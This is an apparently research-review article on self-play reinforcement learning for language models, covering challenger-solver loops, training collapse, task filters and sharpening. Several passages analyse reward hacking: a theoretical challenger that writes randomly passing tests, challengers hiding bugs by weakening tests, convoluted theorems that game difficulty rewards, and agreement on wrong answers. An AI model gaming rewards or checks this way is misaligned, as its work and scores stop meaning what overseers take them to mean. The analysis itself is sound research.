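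Another part of the challenger's reward depends on the task's difficulty. The solver attempts each task eight times. This part of the reward is 1 if two to six attempts match the gold answer, 0.58 if one or seven do, 0.11 if all eight do and 0 if none do. The solver also rates whether the gold answer makes sense for the request.

The tasks became more complex over three iterations. An early task had a single-sentence request and one tool with two parameters. A later task asked for a flight and a hotel, with two tools and eleven parameters, and the flight had to arrive before the hotel booking began.

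Acikgoz and colleagues report that training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five benchmarks from 24.85 to 47.84. The five scores they list after training average 47.3, but this barely changes the gain. Larger models gained much less, about 4.5 points for both a Qwen and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The benchmarks compare the model's tool calls with correct ones, so a higher score doesn't show that the model can complete a long exchange with a customer.

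The same Qwen model averaged 46.06 after training on the best of four existing datasets, which contained 4,000 examples. Tool-R0's lead comes entirely from one benchmark, SealTool, where it scored 83.0 against 72.8. On the other four benchmarks, the model trained on the existing dataset averaged about one point higher. This is weak evidence for Acikgoz and colleagues' conclusion that a model can write a better curriculum for itself than people can. The results suggest that self-written tasks worked about as well as the best available dataset.

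Three altered versions of the method show what mattered in training:

| Version of Tool-R0 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.85 |
| Challenger and solver share weights | 30.42 |
| Challenger not trained | 41.65 |
| Challenger trained without the difficulty reward | 43.54 |
| Full method | 47.84 |

Tool-R0 kept almost three-quarters of its improvement with an untrained challenger, whereas Agent0 lost all of its own. Tool-R0 still filtered the untrained challenger's tasks and checked the solver's answers against gold answers the challenger had written, which I suspect limited the harm. Sharing weights between the challenger and the solver hurt Tool-R0 the most. Acikgoz and colleagues think that learning to invent varied tasks interferes with learning to make precise tool calls. R-Zero also did worse with one shared model, but SPICE and Absolute Zero improved with shared weights,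 so separate models are not always necessary.

### Breaking software and repairing it

A software repository is another ready-made environment, and it often comes with tests. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to put bugs into real code and to repair them:

1. The challenger explores a repository, works out how to run its tests and selects some that pass.
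2. It removes or changes code in several files so that some of those tests fail.
3. It hides the bug by deleting or weakening tests that would reveal it.
4. A program confirms that the selected tests passed on the original code, that enough of them fail on the broken code, and that the weakened tests hide some of the failures. It also restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any test pass again, that file wasn't part of the bug, and the program rejects the task.
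5. The solver gets the broken code, with the deleted parts of the tests as its instructions. It earns 1 if its repair passes all the selected tests in their original form, and −1 if not.

Before checking a repair, the program restores the original test files, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the repository's history, where the solver could have found the original code.

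This works much like Code-as-Task. The original code is the example solution, which must pass the tests, and the broken code is a failure case, which must fail them. But human programmers wrote the original code, so it is a much more reliable solution than one written by a small model. The instructions also come from the tests that decide the reward, so the two are less likely to conflict.

The team started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The model trained only on instructions written as tests, yet it improved on problems described in ordinary language. It also stayed ahead of a model that trained on the same repositories with human-written problem descriptions and ready-made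 tests. However, self-play also relied on some human data, because the challenger chose its tests from those that people had written for each repository.

The challenger needed detailed instructions. When prompted only to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Instructions to remove large pieces of code led to more useful tasks, and the best results came from mixing these removals with bugs made by undoing past changes to the repository. The system also turned the solver's failed repairs into new tasks, whose bugs were more like those that programmers introduce by accident.

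The challenger's reward depended on how many of the solver's attempts succeeded. With eight attempts, the challenger received 0.775 for a bug that the solver repaired once, 0.1 for one repaired four times and −0.575 for one repaired seven times. It received −0.8 if all or none of the attempts succeeded, and −1 if the task was invalid. But a much simpler reward, 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the challenger can't learn much from one noisy number about what makes a bug hard.

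A model trained only to repair a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play did worse than one that also kept creating new bugs. The benefit may come partly from the changing tasks and partly from what the model learns by creating bugs, since it has to understand how a program works to break it without stopping it from running.

Wei and colleagues also describe how a very capable challenger could maximize its expected reward while the solver learned nothing. That reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, so a challenger that can write the tests can include one that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. Banning random numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the test could calculate an apparently random result from the text of the solver's code and make an exception for the original code. The argument is theoretical, but it shows that a task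 can pass reasonable checks and still be useless. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the challenger close to its original instructions and giving it a wide range of real code to work from.

### How developers build environments for larger models

Developers of much larger models now use agents to create training environments too. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that created 1,827 of them. The agent builds an environment and a set of tools, then writes a task, a solution and a function that checks the result. It makes the task harder in steps, updating the solution and the checking function each time, and adds tools if the existing ones are no longer sufficient.

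These parts are much like those of Code-as-Task, but here the agent also builds the environment. DeepSeek used other sources for other skills. For programming, it took real problem reports and their fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 turned these into tens of thousands of environments where a model could practise. People had supplied both the problem and a working solution, and the agent had to make the old code run again.

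By September 2026, DeepSeek had added more ways to find faulty tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), one agent prepares a coding task with its tests, tries it out and removes anything that would reveal the solution. Several other agents then attempt it. A separate inspection agent reads the task and the attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to earn the reward without doing the work.

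Checking the description against the tests could catch the incomplete instructions that remained in Self-Challenging Agents. Running only the example solution can't detect them, but an agent that reads the instruction and sees where others got stuck might. The inspection agent is still a language model, so it may overlook the same missing detail as the agent that wrote the task. DeepSeek supplements its invented tasks with new environments based on real work, which it builds from examples of the model's failures that employees submit.

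The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, in which one agent builds the software environment, another writes the tests and a third describes the problem. In CLI-Gym, agents break a working computer environment to create repair tasks, much as the challenger does in Self-play SWE-RL.

Outsiders can't easily check how well DeepSeek's original method worked because, according to *Agent World Model* (2026), the company released neither the environments for DeepSeek-V3.2 nor the system that generated them. *Agent World Model* presents an open alternative, which produced 1,000 environments with their own databases, covering areas such as shopping, finance and travel. With open environments, other researchers can repeat the kind of inspection Zhou and colleagues did by hand and count how often a reward is wrong.

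## Why do self-play loops stall or collapse?

The loops described so far improved their models, but most of them ran only briefly. R-Zero's models began to decline after one to three iterations, and SPICE's run ended after 640. Longer runs often stall, which means that the model stops improving, or collapse, which means that it ends up worse than before. Four different failures can cause this:

| Failure | What happens | Sign during training |
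|---|---|---|
| Agreement on wrong answers | A solver that earns reward for agreeing with itself settles on one answer, right or wrong | Agreement rises while accuracy falls |
| Difficult but useless tasks | The challenger earns its reward with convoluted tasks | The solver completes many new tasks but gets no better at the ones that matter |
| Loss of variety | The solver's attempts, or the challenger's tasks, become nearly alike | Pass rates pile up at 0% and 100%, or new tasks repeat old ones |
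| Running out of new tasks | The solver masters what the challenger can write | Hardly any new task is suitable for training |

Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to weak evaluators. This explanation fits wrong agreement well, but some of the loops below stalled or collapsed even though a reliable program checked every answer.

### Agreement on wrong answers

R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reward on fixed sets of mathematics problems, without a challenger. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 32 answers to each problem. On two of the three problem sets, its test scores peaked about as high as those of a model trained with the true answers.

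On the third set, the roughly 17,000 problems from *DAPO*, the scores rose just as fast at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model now wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question, and its reward was higher than ever. The reward measures only agreement, so giving one fixed answer to every question gets the same reward as solving every problem correctly.

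He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how voting reinforces itself. Let p be the probability that the model gives the currently most common answer to a problem. If training made full use of one round of votes, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its previous version. Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). Suppose this factor is 2 and p starts at 60%, so the odds are 1.5. Over three rounds, the odds grow to 3, 6 and 12, and p grows to 75%, 86% and 92%. A real training step raises p by only part of this amount. If the most common answer stays the same, p approaches 100% whether or not that answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

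He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial preferred answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

This theory explains why confidence grows, but not why accuracy can fall almost to zero. If the model settled on its first majority answer to each problem, it would end up as accurate as those majority answers. For example, if single attempts were right 50% of the time and majorities 60%, training would raise accuracy to 60% and then stop. The model can end up giving one answer to everything only if training on some problems changes its answers to others. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a newer theory of these rewards, also treats one problem at a time and explicitly leaves out this interaction,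 so it doesn't explain the fall to near-zero accuracy either.

The effect of training-set size fits this explanation. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems, using majority votes as the reward. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In another run, they chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model came to give those wrong answers consistently, yet its scores on two mathematics competitions still rose. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches others. This makes voting fairly safe for adapting a model to a small set of problems, but a self-play loop keeps adding new ones.

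In a comparison of voting with four rewards for confidence, all five methods eventually declined in nearly every setting. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Two other methods rewarded low average uncertainty per token and led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Voting lasted longer, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

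The starting model strongly affects when collapse occurs. With voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while another 1.5B Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions stayed accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. He et al. therefore propose using a short run with voting to choose a model for further training.

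Some collapses do more damage than others. Shafayat and colleagues' model produced gibberish, but in the collapses that *Co-rewarding* (2025) examined, the model mostly kept its structured reasoning and gave a wrong but consistent final answer in the box. Its scores on coding and general knowledge hardly changed. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking the model on a small set of problems with known correct answers and stopping training when its score peaks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a safeguard, TTRL-Guard, that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

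### What a gate can prevent

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated too much on rewards. They vary the reward independently of the gate, the filter that decides which tasks enter training. Their task resembles Absolute Zero's deduction puzzles, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both proposes and solves the tasks.

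The experiment has three settings:

- **Gate:** When it is on, a program enters training only if it runs without error and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any task in a readable format enters.
- **Solver's reward:** With the true reward, the solver earns 1 for matching the interpreter's output. With the agreement reward, it earns the share of its 16 attempts that give the same answer. If 12 attempts agree, each of them earns 0.75.
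- **Challenger's reward:** The challenger earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts. The pass rate depends either on the interpreter's output or on the output that the challenger itself claimed.

They ran seven combinations, first in Python and then in a small artificial language, with these final accuracies:

| Gate | Challenger's reward based on | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
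|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Interpreter | True | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | True | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run learned when the gate was on and collapsed when it was off. With the gate on, replacing the true reward with one based on agreement lowered the score by only about four points. The gate made the same difference in tests of predicting a program's input and of writing code.

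The ungated Python runs collapsed under both rewards. With the agreement reward, the solver reached almost complete agreement on wrong answers within about 200 steps. With the true reward, the challenger filled the training pool with programs whose output can change between runs. For example, Python may print the same set of words in a different order each time. No solver can reliably predict such output, so even a reward based on the real result becomes noise.

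The artificial language removes this second problem. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. For example, if x is 2 and y is 5, MAX(ADD(x, y), x) is always 7. The ungated runs with a true reward stayed near their starting accuracy because the language rules out ambiguous tasks. The runs with the agreement reward still fell well below their starting accuracy.

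Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that, without one, no reward they tested is enough. The second conclusion holds only for Python. The artificial-language results are also imprecise. Each comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about four points, so the ungated run that scored 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the gated run that scored 0.60.

### Why a better-informed challenger made things worse

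The ungated Python runs with the agreement reward collapsed faster when the challenger's reward used the interpreter's real output than when it used the challenger's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one would expect using the real output to be safer.

They suggest that the better-informed challenger learns to write clean programs with definite outputs. The solver's attempts at these programs can all agree on one answer sooner, and its reward rises with agreement whether or not the answer is right. With the gate on, the same challenger and solver reward led to an accuracy of 0.67, so the combination is harmful only when faulty tasks can also enter.

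The explanation is plausible but not well established. Pu and colleagues write elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite result. Both Python runs also ended near zero, so the effect there was only on speed. In the artificial language, the run with the better-informed challenger ended higher (0.38 against 0.18). The paper reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much these results vary by chance.

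### How much leakage a loop tolerates

Pu and colleagues also tried partly closed gates, which let each faulty program into training with a fixed probability, the leak rate. They used the agreement reward with a challenger that relied on its own claims.

The leak rate is the share of faulty programs that get into the training tasks, not the share of training tasks that are faulty. Suppose the challenger writes 100 programs, of which 50 work reliably and 50 are faulty. At a leak rate of 20%, ten faulty programs join the 50 good ones and make up 17% of the training tasks. At 40%, 20 join them and make up 29%. The share grows if the challenger starts to write more faulty programs.

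Test accuracy on the Python task was 0.674 with no leakage, 0.668 at a leak rate of 5% and 0.651 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. Problems appeared in the training data at a much lower leak rate. The gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy was 0.16 with a strict gate and 0.44 at a leak rate of 5%.

A developer who watched only the average score across several kinds of test would have missed the collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, this average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the model could no longer do the task it was training on.

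Pu and colleagues compare this with research on fixed sets of problems, where models can learn well even from a verifier that makes many mistakes. One study they cite found that training kept most of its benefit when up to 15% of the verdicts were wrong. In self-play, faulty tasks also influence which tasks the challenger writes next, so errors can multiply.

They then tested whether a model could tolerate leakage once it had learned the basics. They kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 5%. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. This is odd, because the same leak rate had hardly mattered when it was applied from the first step. Chance differences between runs may be large, so the exact point at which leakage becomes dangerous is uncertain.

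### Difficult tasks that teach the solver nothing

A gate that checks whether tasks are valid doesn't measure whether they are useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using formal theorems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's compiler checks every step of a proof, so the solver can't earn a reward for a false proof, and the challenger doesn't need to supply an answer with each theorem.

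They collected 3,323 theorems and tried to get a model to prove as many as possible. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs:

1. The challenger sees a theorem that the solver has never proved and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one, and the compiler checks them.
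3. The guide, whose weights stay fixed, scores how useful and how clear each new theorem is.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proves more than half the time. The challenger trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

The difficulty part of the reward is 1 minus the pass rate. It is zero if no attempt succeeded or if the pass rate was among the highest 30% in that round. The guide's score is

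max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero, so the theorem gets no reward even if its difficulty suits the solver. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates its relevance as 4, its complexity as 1 and its redundancy as 0. The guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward before scaling is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

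Without the guide, the challenger gradually learned to write tangled theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. A made-up example is a theorem concluding that x is even, or y is greater than 5, or x + y is a square. The solver needs to prove only one alternative, but it has to find out which one it can prove. Such theorems can have a moderate pass rate without teaching the solver anything about the theorem the challenger was supposed to help with. The unguided challenger supplied more usable training problems than the guided one, yet the solver proved fewer of the original theorems.

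Bailey and colleagues ran the loop for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments, and fitted a curve to estimate where each version would level off:

| Version | Original theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Challenger doesn't see unproved theorems, no guide | No better than reinforcement learning alone |
| Challenger not trained | Better than reinforcement learning alone |
| Challenger trained without the guide | Levels off at an estimated 65.5% |
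| Full method | Levels off at an estimated 67.1% |

The full method's estimated limit was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. Most of this advantage seems to come from showing the challenger unproved theorems, since a challenger that wrote theorems without seeing them gave no improvement. The guide added 1.6 points, but this small gain is somewhat uncertain because the estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data go into the fit. The guided version was still ahead throughout the run.

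After 6.3 million proof attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model did with four attempts per theorem. This is an impressive way to get more out of a small model, but it doesn't make the small model the better prover, because the loop used roughly 1,900 attempts per original theorem, including attempts at theorems it wrote. A theorem counted as proved if any attempt succeeded.

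The loop proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never proved. This is a fairer sign of progress, although even here the loop had made about twice as many attempts.

The guide also depends more on people than the name "self-guidance" suggests. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, identified their flaws and rewrote the guide's prompt to penalize them, including unrelated alternatives joined by "or". They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so it would use the required format. A fixed prompt can discourage flaws that people have already seen, but a challenger may find new ones. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a guide that learns which tasks have helped.

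### When every attempt looks the same

Self-play also needs variety in the solver's attempts. Bailey and colleagues reran their experiment using CISPO, a training method that, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The solver soon wrote nearly the same proof on every attempt at a theorem. If all eight attempts are alike, they usually all succeed or all fail, and the challenger gets no reward either way. The challenger therefore couldn't learn which theorems to write, and self-play ended up no better than CISPO alone. The solver's training method can stop the challenger from learning even if the challenger's reward is exact.

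A loss of variety may also explain some collapses in which the model doesn't set its own tasks. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed set of programming problems, and a program graded each solution as right or wrong. In one run, the model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. Lin suggests that training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model to a few brittle ones.

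That curve comes from a single run with REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO. Lin also trained models in ten 20-step stages and repeated the experiment several times. The average final success rate was 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. With both methods, the model ended a stage about 17 points below its best result in that stage. Stopping each stage near its peak raised the final rate with REINFORCE to 22.2%, but the rate with GRPO fell to 17.0% because one of three runs collapsed in the last stage.

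The challenger can lose variety too. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 requests and measured how many distinct kinds they contained. Without starting examples, the most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1, while the 175 human-written tasks from Self-Instruct scored 20.0. When the prompt drew on that whole collection, the score rose to 29.1, but methods that built on a few examples at a time stayed close to 20. Even strong models, then, write a rather narrow range of tasks unless outside material broadens it. The experiment measured variety in a single round of writing and did not test whether the extra variety improved training.

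### Running out of new tasks

A loop can avoid all these problems and still stall. In Pu and colleagues' strictly gated runs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while the challenger supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly by repeating stored problems until about step 440, when it stagnated. By the end, only about 0.7% of the challenger's proposals entered the training pool.

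Relaxing the gate didn't help. The share of usable proposals stayed about the same at leak rates up to 20% and rose only once the solver had collapsed. Usable proposals were scarce mainly because the challenger rarely wrote problems of the right difficulty for the improved solver. In Self-Challenging Agents, by contrast, only about 5% of drafts passed, because most contained errors. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks instead of relaxing the gate.

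Bailey and colleagues found a similar limit when they didn't train their challenger. The solver soon mastered most of what the challenger wrote, and the loop became ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Yu and colleagues examined a different kind of self-training, which reused answers the model had labelled itself. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three iterations, but further training helped little or made it worse. Accumulated errors in the model's own labels probably also contributed.

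Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, try to define what new tasks must contain for learning to continue. They distinguish patterns in the data that a particular model can learn from whatever still looks random to it. Given the data X, they look for the model P, within fixed limits on size and computation, that minimizes

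|P| + E[log(1/P(X))]

The first term, |P|, is the length of the shortest useful description of the model. It measures the learnable structure in the data, called epiplexity. The second term is the surprise that remains when this model predicts the data. A million copies of "2 + 2 = 4" score low on both terms. Random digits score low on structure and high on surprise. A good set of tasks contains a lot of structure that the model being trained hasn't yet learned but could.

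They estimate this quantity by training a model on the data and measuring how much better it predicts each token after training than when that token first appeared. If encoding 1,000 tokens takes an average of 3 bits each at first and 2 bits after training, the model has learned about 1,000 bits. When they applied the measure to Absolute Zero's three types of puzzle over repeated rounds of self-play, it fluctuated strongly instead of rising.

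Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting improvement:

- Writing and checking tasks must remain easier than solving them, and the challenger and verifier must improve along with the solver.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more computation for each answer.
- The system must look for outside information that suits its current weaknesses.

On the last point, Liu and colleagues consider a fixed collection of documents like SPICE's too limited. *WIST*, which searches the web during training, is closer to what they want, and it mostly beat SPICE. The evidence that capacity needs to grow is weaker, since Bailey and colleagues' solver kept making progress for 200 rounds at a fixed size. Liu and colleagues did not build a system that meets all three conditions, so their experiments show that the supply of learnable information is irregular but don't show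 that their remedy works.

They also acknowledge that the measure is new and that not everything a model can learn is useful. An unguided challenger's convoluted theorems might contain plenty of learnable structure without helping the solver prove its target theorems.

### Does the filter or the reward matter more?

Pu and colleagues think that what enters training matters more than how the loop rewards it. He and colleagues conclude that rewards derived only from the model's own answers will eventually fail, however carefully the training is tuned. The two claims conflict over a loop that strictly filters what enters training and rewards agreement among the model's own answers. Pu and colleagues found such a loop stable, but He and colleagues' theory predicts that it will eventually decline.

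Experiments on fixed problems suggest that a gate may only postpone this decline. The *DAPO* problems have definite whole-number answers, so a filter like Pu and colleagues' would probably have rejected few of them. Voting on these problems still led to collapse in experiments by He and colleagues and by Shafayat and colleagues. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, which may have been too few to see a collapse, since He and colleagues' most stable version lasted about 1,000. The results could also differ because the agreement rewards were slightly different, or because the most common answer may usually be right when the task is to predict a short program's output. Only a much longer gated run could show whether its stability lasts.

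The claim that no reward can replace the gate also rests on a narrow range of rewards. Pu and colleagues reward the challenger most when the solver always fails, which encourages impossible tasks unless the gate removes them. Absolute Zero gives no reward in that case, and R-Zero and SPICE give almost none. Giving little or no reward for tasks the solver always fails might make an ungated loop more stable, although the challenger could still score well by proposing a program with two equally likely outputs.

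Even after a gate removes invalid tasks, the reward can matter considerably. Bailey and colleagues' Lean problems had an exact verifier, yet their challenger wrote useless theorems when it was rewarded only for difficulty. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a reward from the model itself did not collapse. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, then check its own result. Around step 200, the check became less accurate for a while as the solver exploited its weaknesses, but it recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. Checking this arithmetic is far easier than finding the expression, which is not true of most questions.

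The gate and the reward don't fully explain collapse, because Lin's model collapsed on sound problems with a correct grader. Lin's results don't show that such collapses are inevitable, though, since Shafayat and colleagues' comparison model also trained on fixed problems with true answers and kept improving after their voting model had collapsed. The training method and its settings probably explain much of the difference between Lin's model and the comparison model.

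The gate and the true reward both bring in information that the model did not produce. When Pu and colleagues' solver trained on agreement alone, the Python interpreter still filtered its training programs. Their result shows that a self-made reward can work behind an outside filter, but not that a loop can work without outside checks. It makes sense to remove invalid tasks first, because no reward can teach a model to predict a random output, and then to design a reward that distinguishes useful tasks from merely difficult ones.

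These recommendations are based on experiments with few models and tasks. Pu and colleagues used one 4-billion-parameter model, Bailey and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter model and a single collection of theorems, and He and colleagues mostly used one 1.7-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the experiments concern mathematics or code, where a program can run a task or check a proof. No equally strict check exists for essays or advice, so a model would have to judge both whether a task is valid and whether the response is good.

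## Do these loops teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Even a stable loop may only make a model more consistent at things it could already do. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one of 100 attempts and, after training, in 60 of 100. Its score rises sharply, but the base model could already solve the problem. If instead the base model would not have solved it in any feasible number of attempts, training has, for practical purposes, given the model a new ability.

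*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls these outcomes sharpening and expansion. Sharpening raises the chance of success in a single attempt but leaves success over many attempts unchanged or lowers it. Expansion raises success over many attempts too.

### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then, as *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) sets out,

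pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take an invented test with two problems. The base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 39% | 50% |
| 8 | 58% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

Anyone who wants a single answer is much better off with the trained model, but it can no longer solve problem B.

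A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could in principle write almost any solution. Failing in a given number of attempts therefore doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem, and a claim that training taught something new has to state how many attempts the base model had.

### Why a model can learn from its own judgement

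Training a model only on its own output often helps, even though a result in information theory implies that the model cannot gain information it didn't already have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) introduced sharpening as an explanation. On this account, a model may recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one, and training on the answers it rates highly makes those answers easier to produce.

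In this original sense, sharpening means moving a model towards the answers it rates highest, whatever happens to pass@k. If r(y) is the model's rating of an answer y, the new probability of that answer is proportional to

π(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π(y) is the old probability of answer y, and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its earlier version. In the simplest case, the rating is the logarithm of π(y). With β = 1, training then squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. This change helps only if the more likely answers tend to be the correct ones. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 responses often beat the usual method of picking the most likely token at each step.

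Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain this way. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

The model f writes answers and the model g scores them. J(f) is the average accuracy of f's answers, and J(f[w(û_g)]) is their average accuracy after weighting by g's scores, for example by keeping only answers that score above a threshold. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

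Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. It then judges them, accepting 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the incorrect ones. Of the 50 it keeps, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the original 100, so the gap is 20 points. If it accepted half of each kind, 40% of the kept answers would be correct and the gap would be zero. To create a positive gap, the model must accept correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones, which is a more exact condition than the common summary that it must be better at judging than at generating. Training on the kept answers then raises accuracy by about the size of the gap, minus whatever the model fails to learn from them.

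Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Two of their tasks show how much the gap depends on the task and the model:

| Task | Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| Factual questions | 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

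A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer, which is a good reason to give a challenger documents. Checking a sudoku grid is in theory far easier than filling one, but only the largest models could use this advantage. On mathematics, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with the computation spent on pretraining, at least for some ways of judging. Song and colleagues report that the smallest models had almost no positive gaps, although another of their tables lists a gap of 3.4 points for a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion parameters.

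When the researchers repeated the process, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

A majority vote is also a judgement of this kind. In R-Zero's third iteration, the gap between voting and single attempts was still at least 12 points. Once all attempts agree, the vote gives the same answer as any single attempt, so the gap is zero.

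When a reliable program checks the answers, the model's ability to judge them is no longer a limit, because every answer the program accepts is correct. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement has come with the strongest verifiers, such as proof checkers, and the weakest with self-assessment. But the program can only reward solutions that the model finds.

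### Evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model's reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, code and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning with true answers. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

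In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

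The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain on new problems, with little loss in success over 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt success by only 3.2 points and lowered success over 256 attempts by 4.4 points. The loss also depended on the algorithm. After training with Reinforce++, one of the six tested, the model's success over 256 attempts was slightly higher than the base model's.

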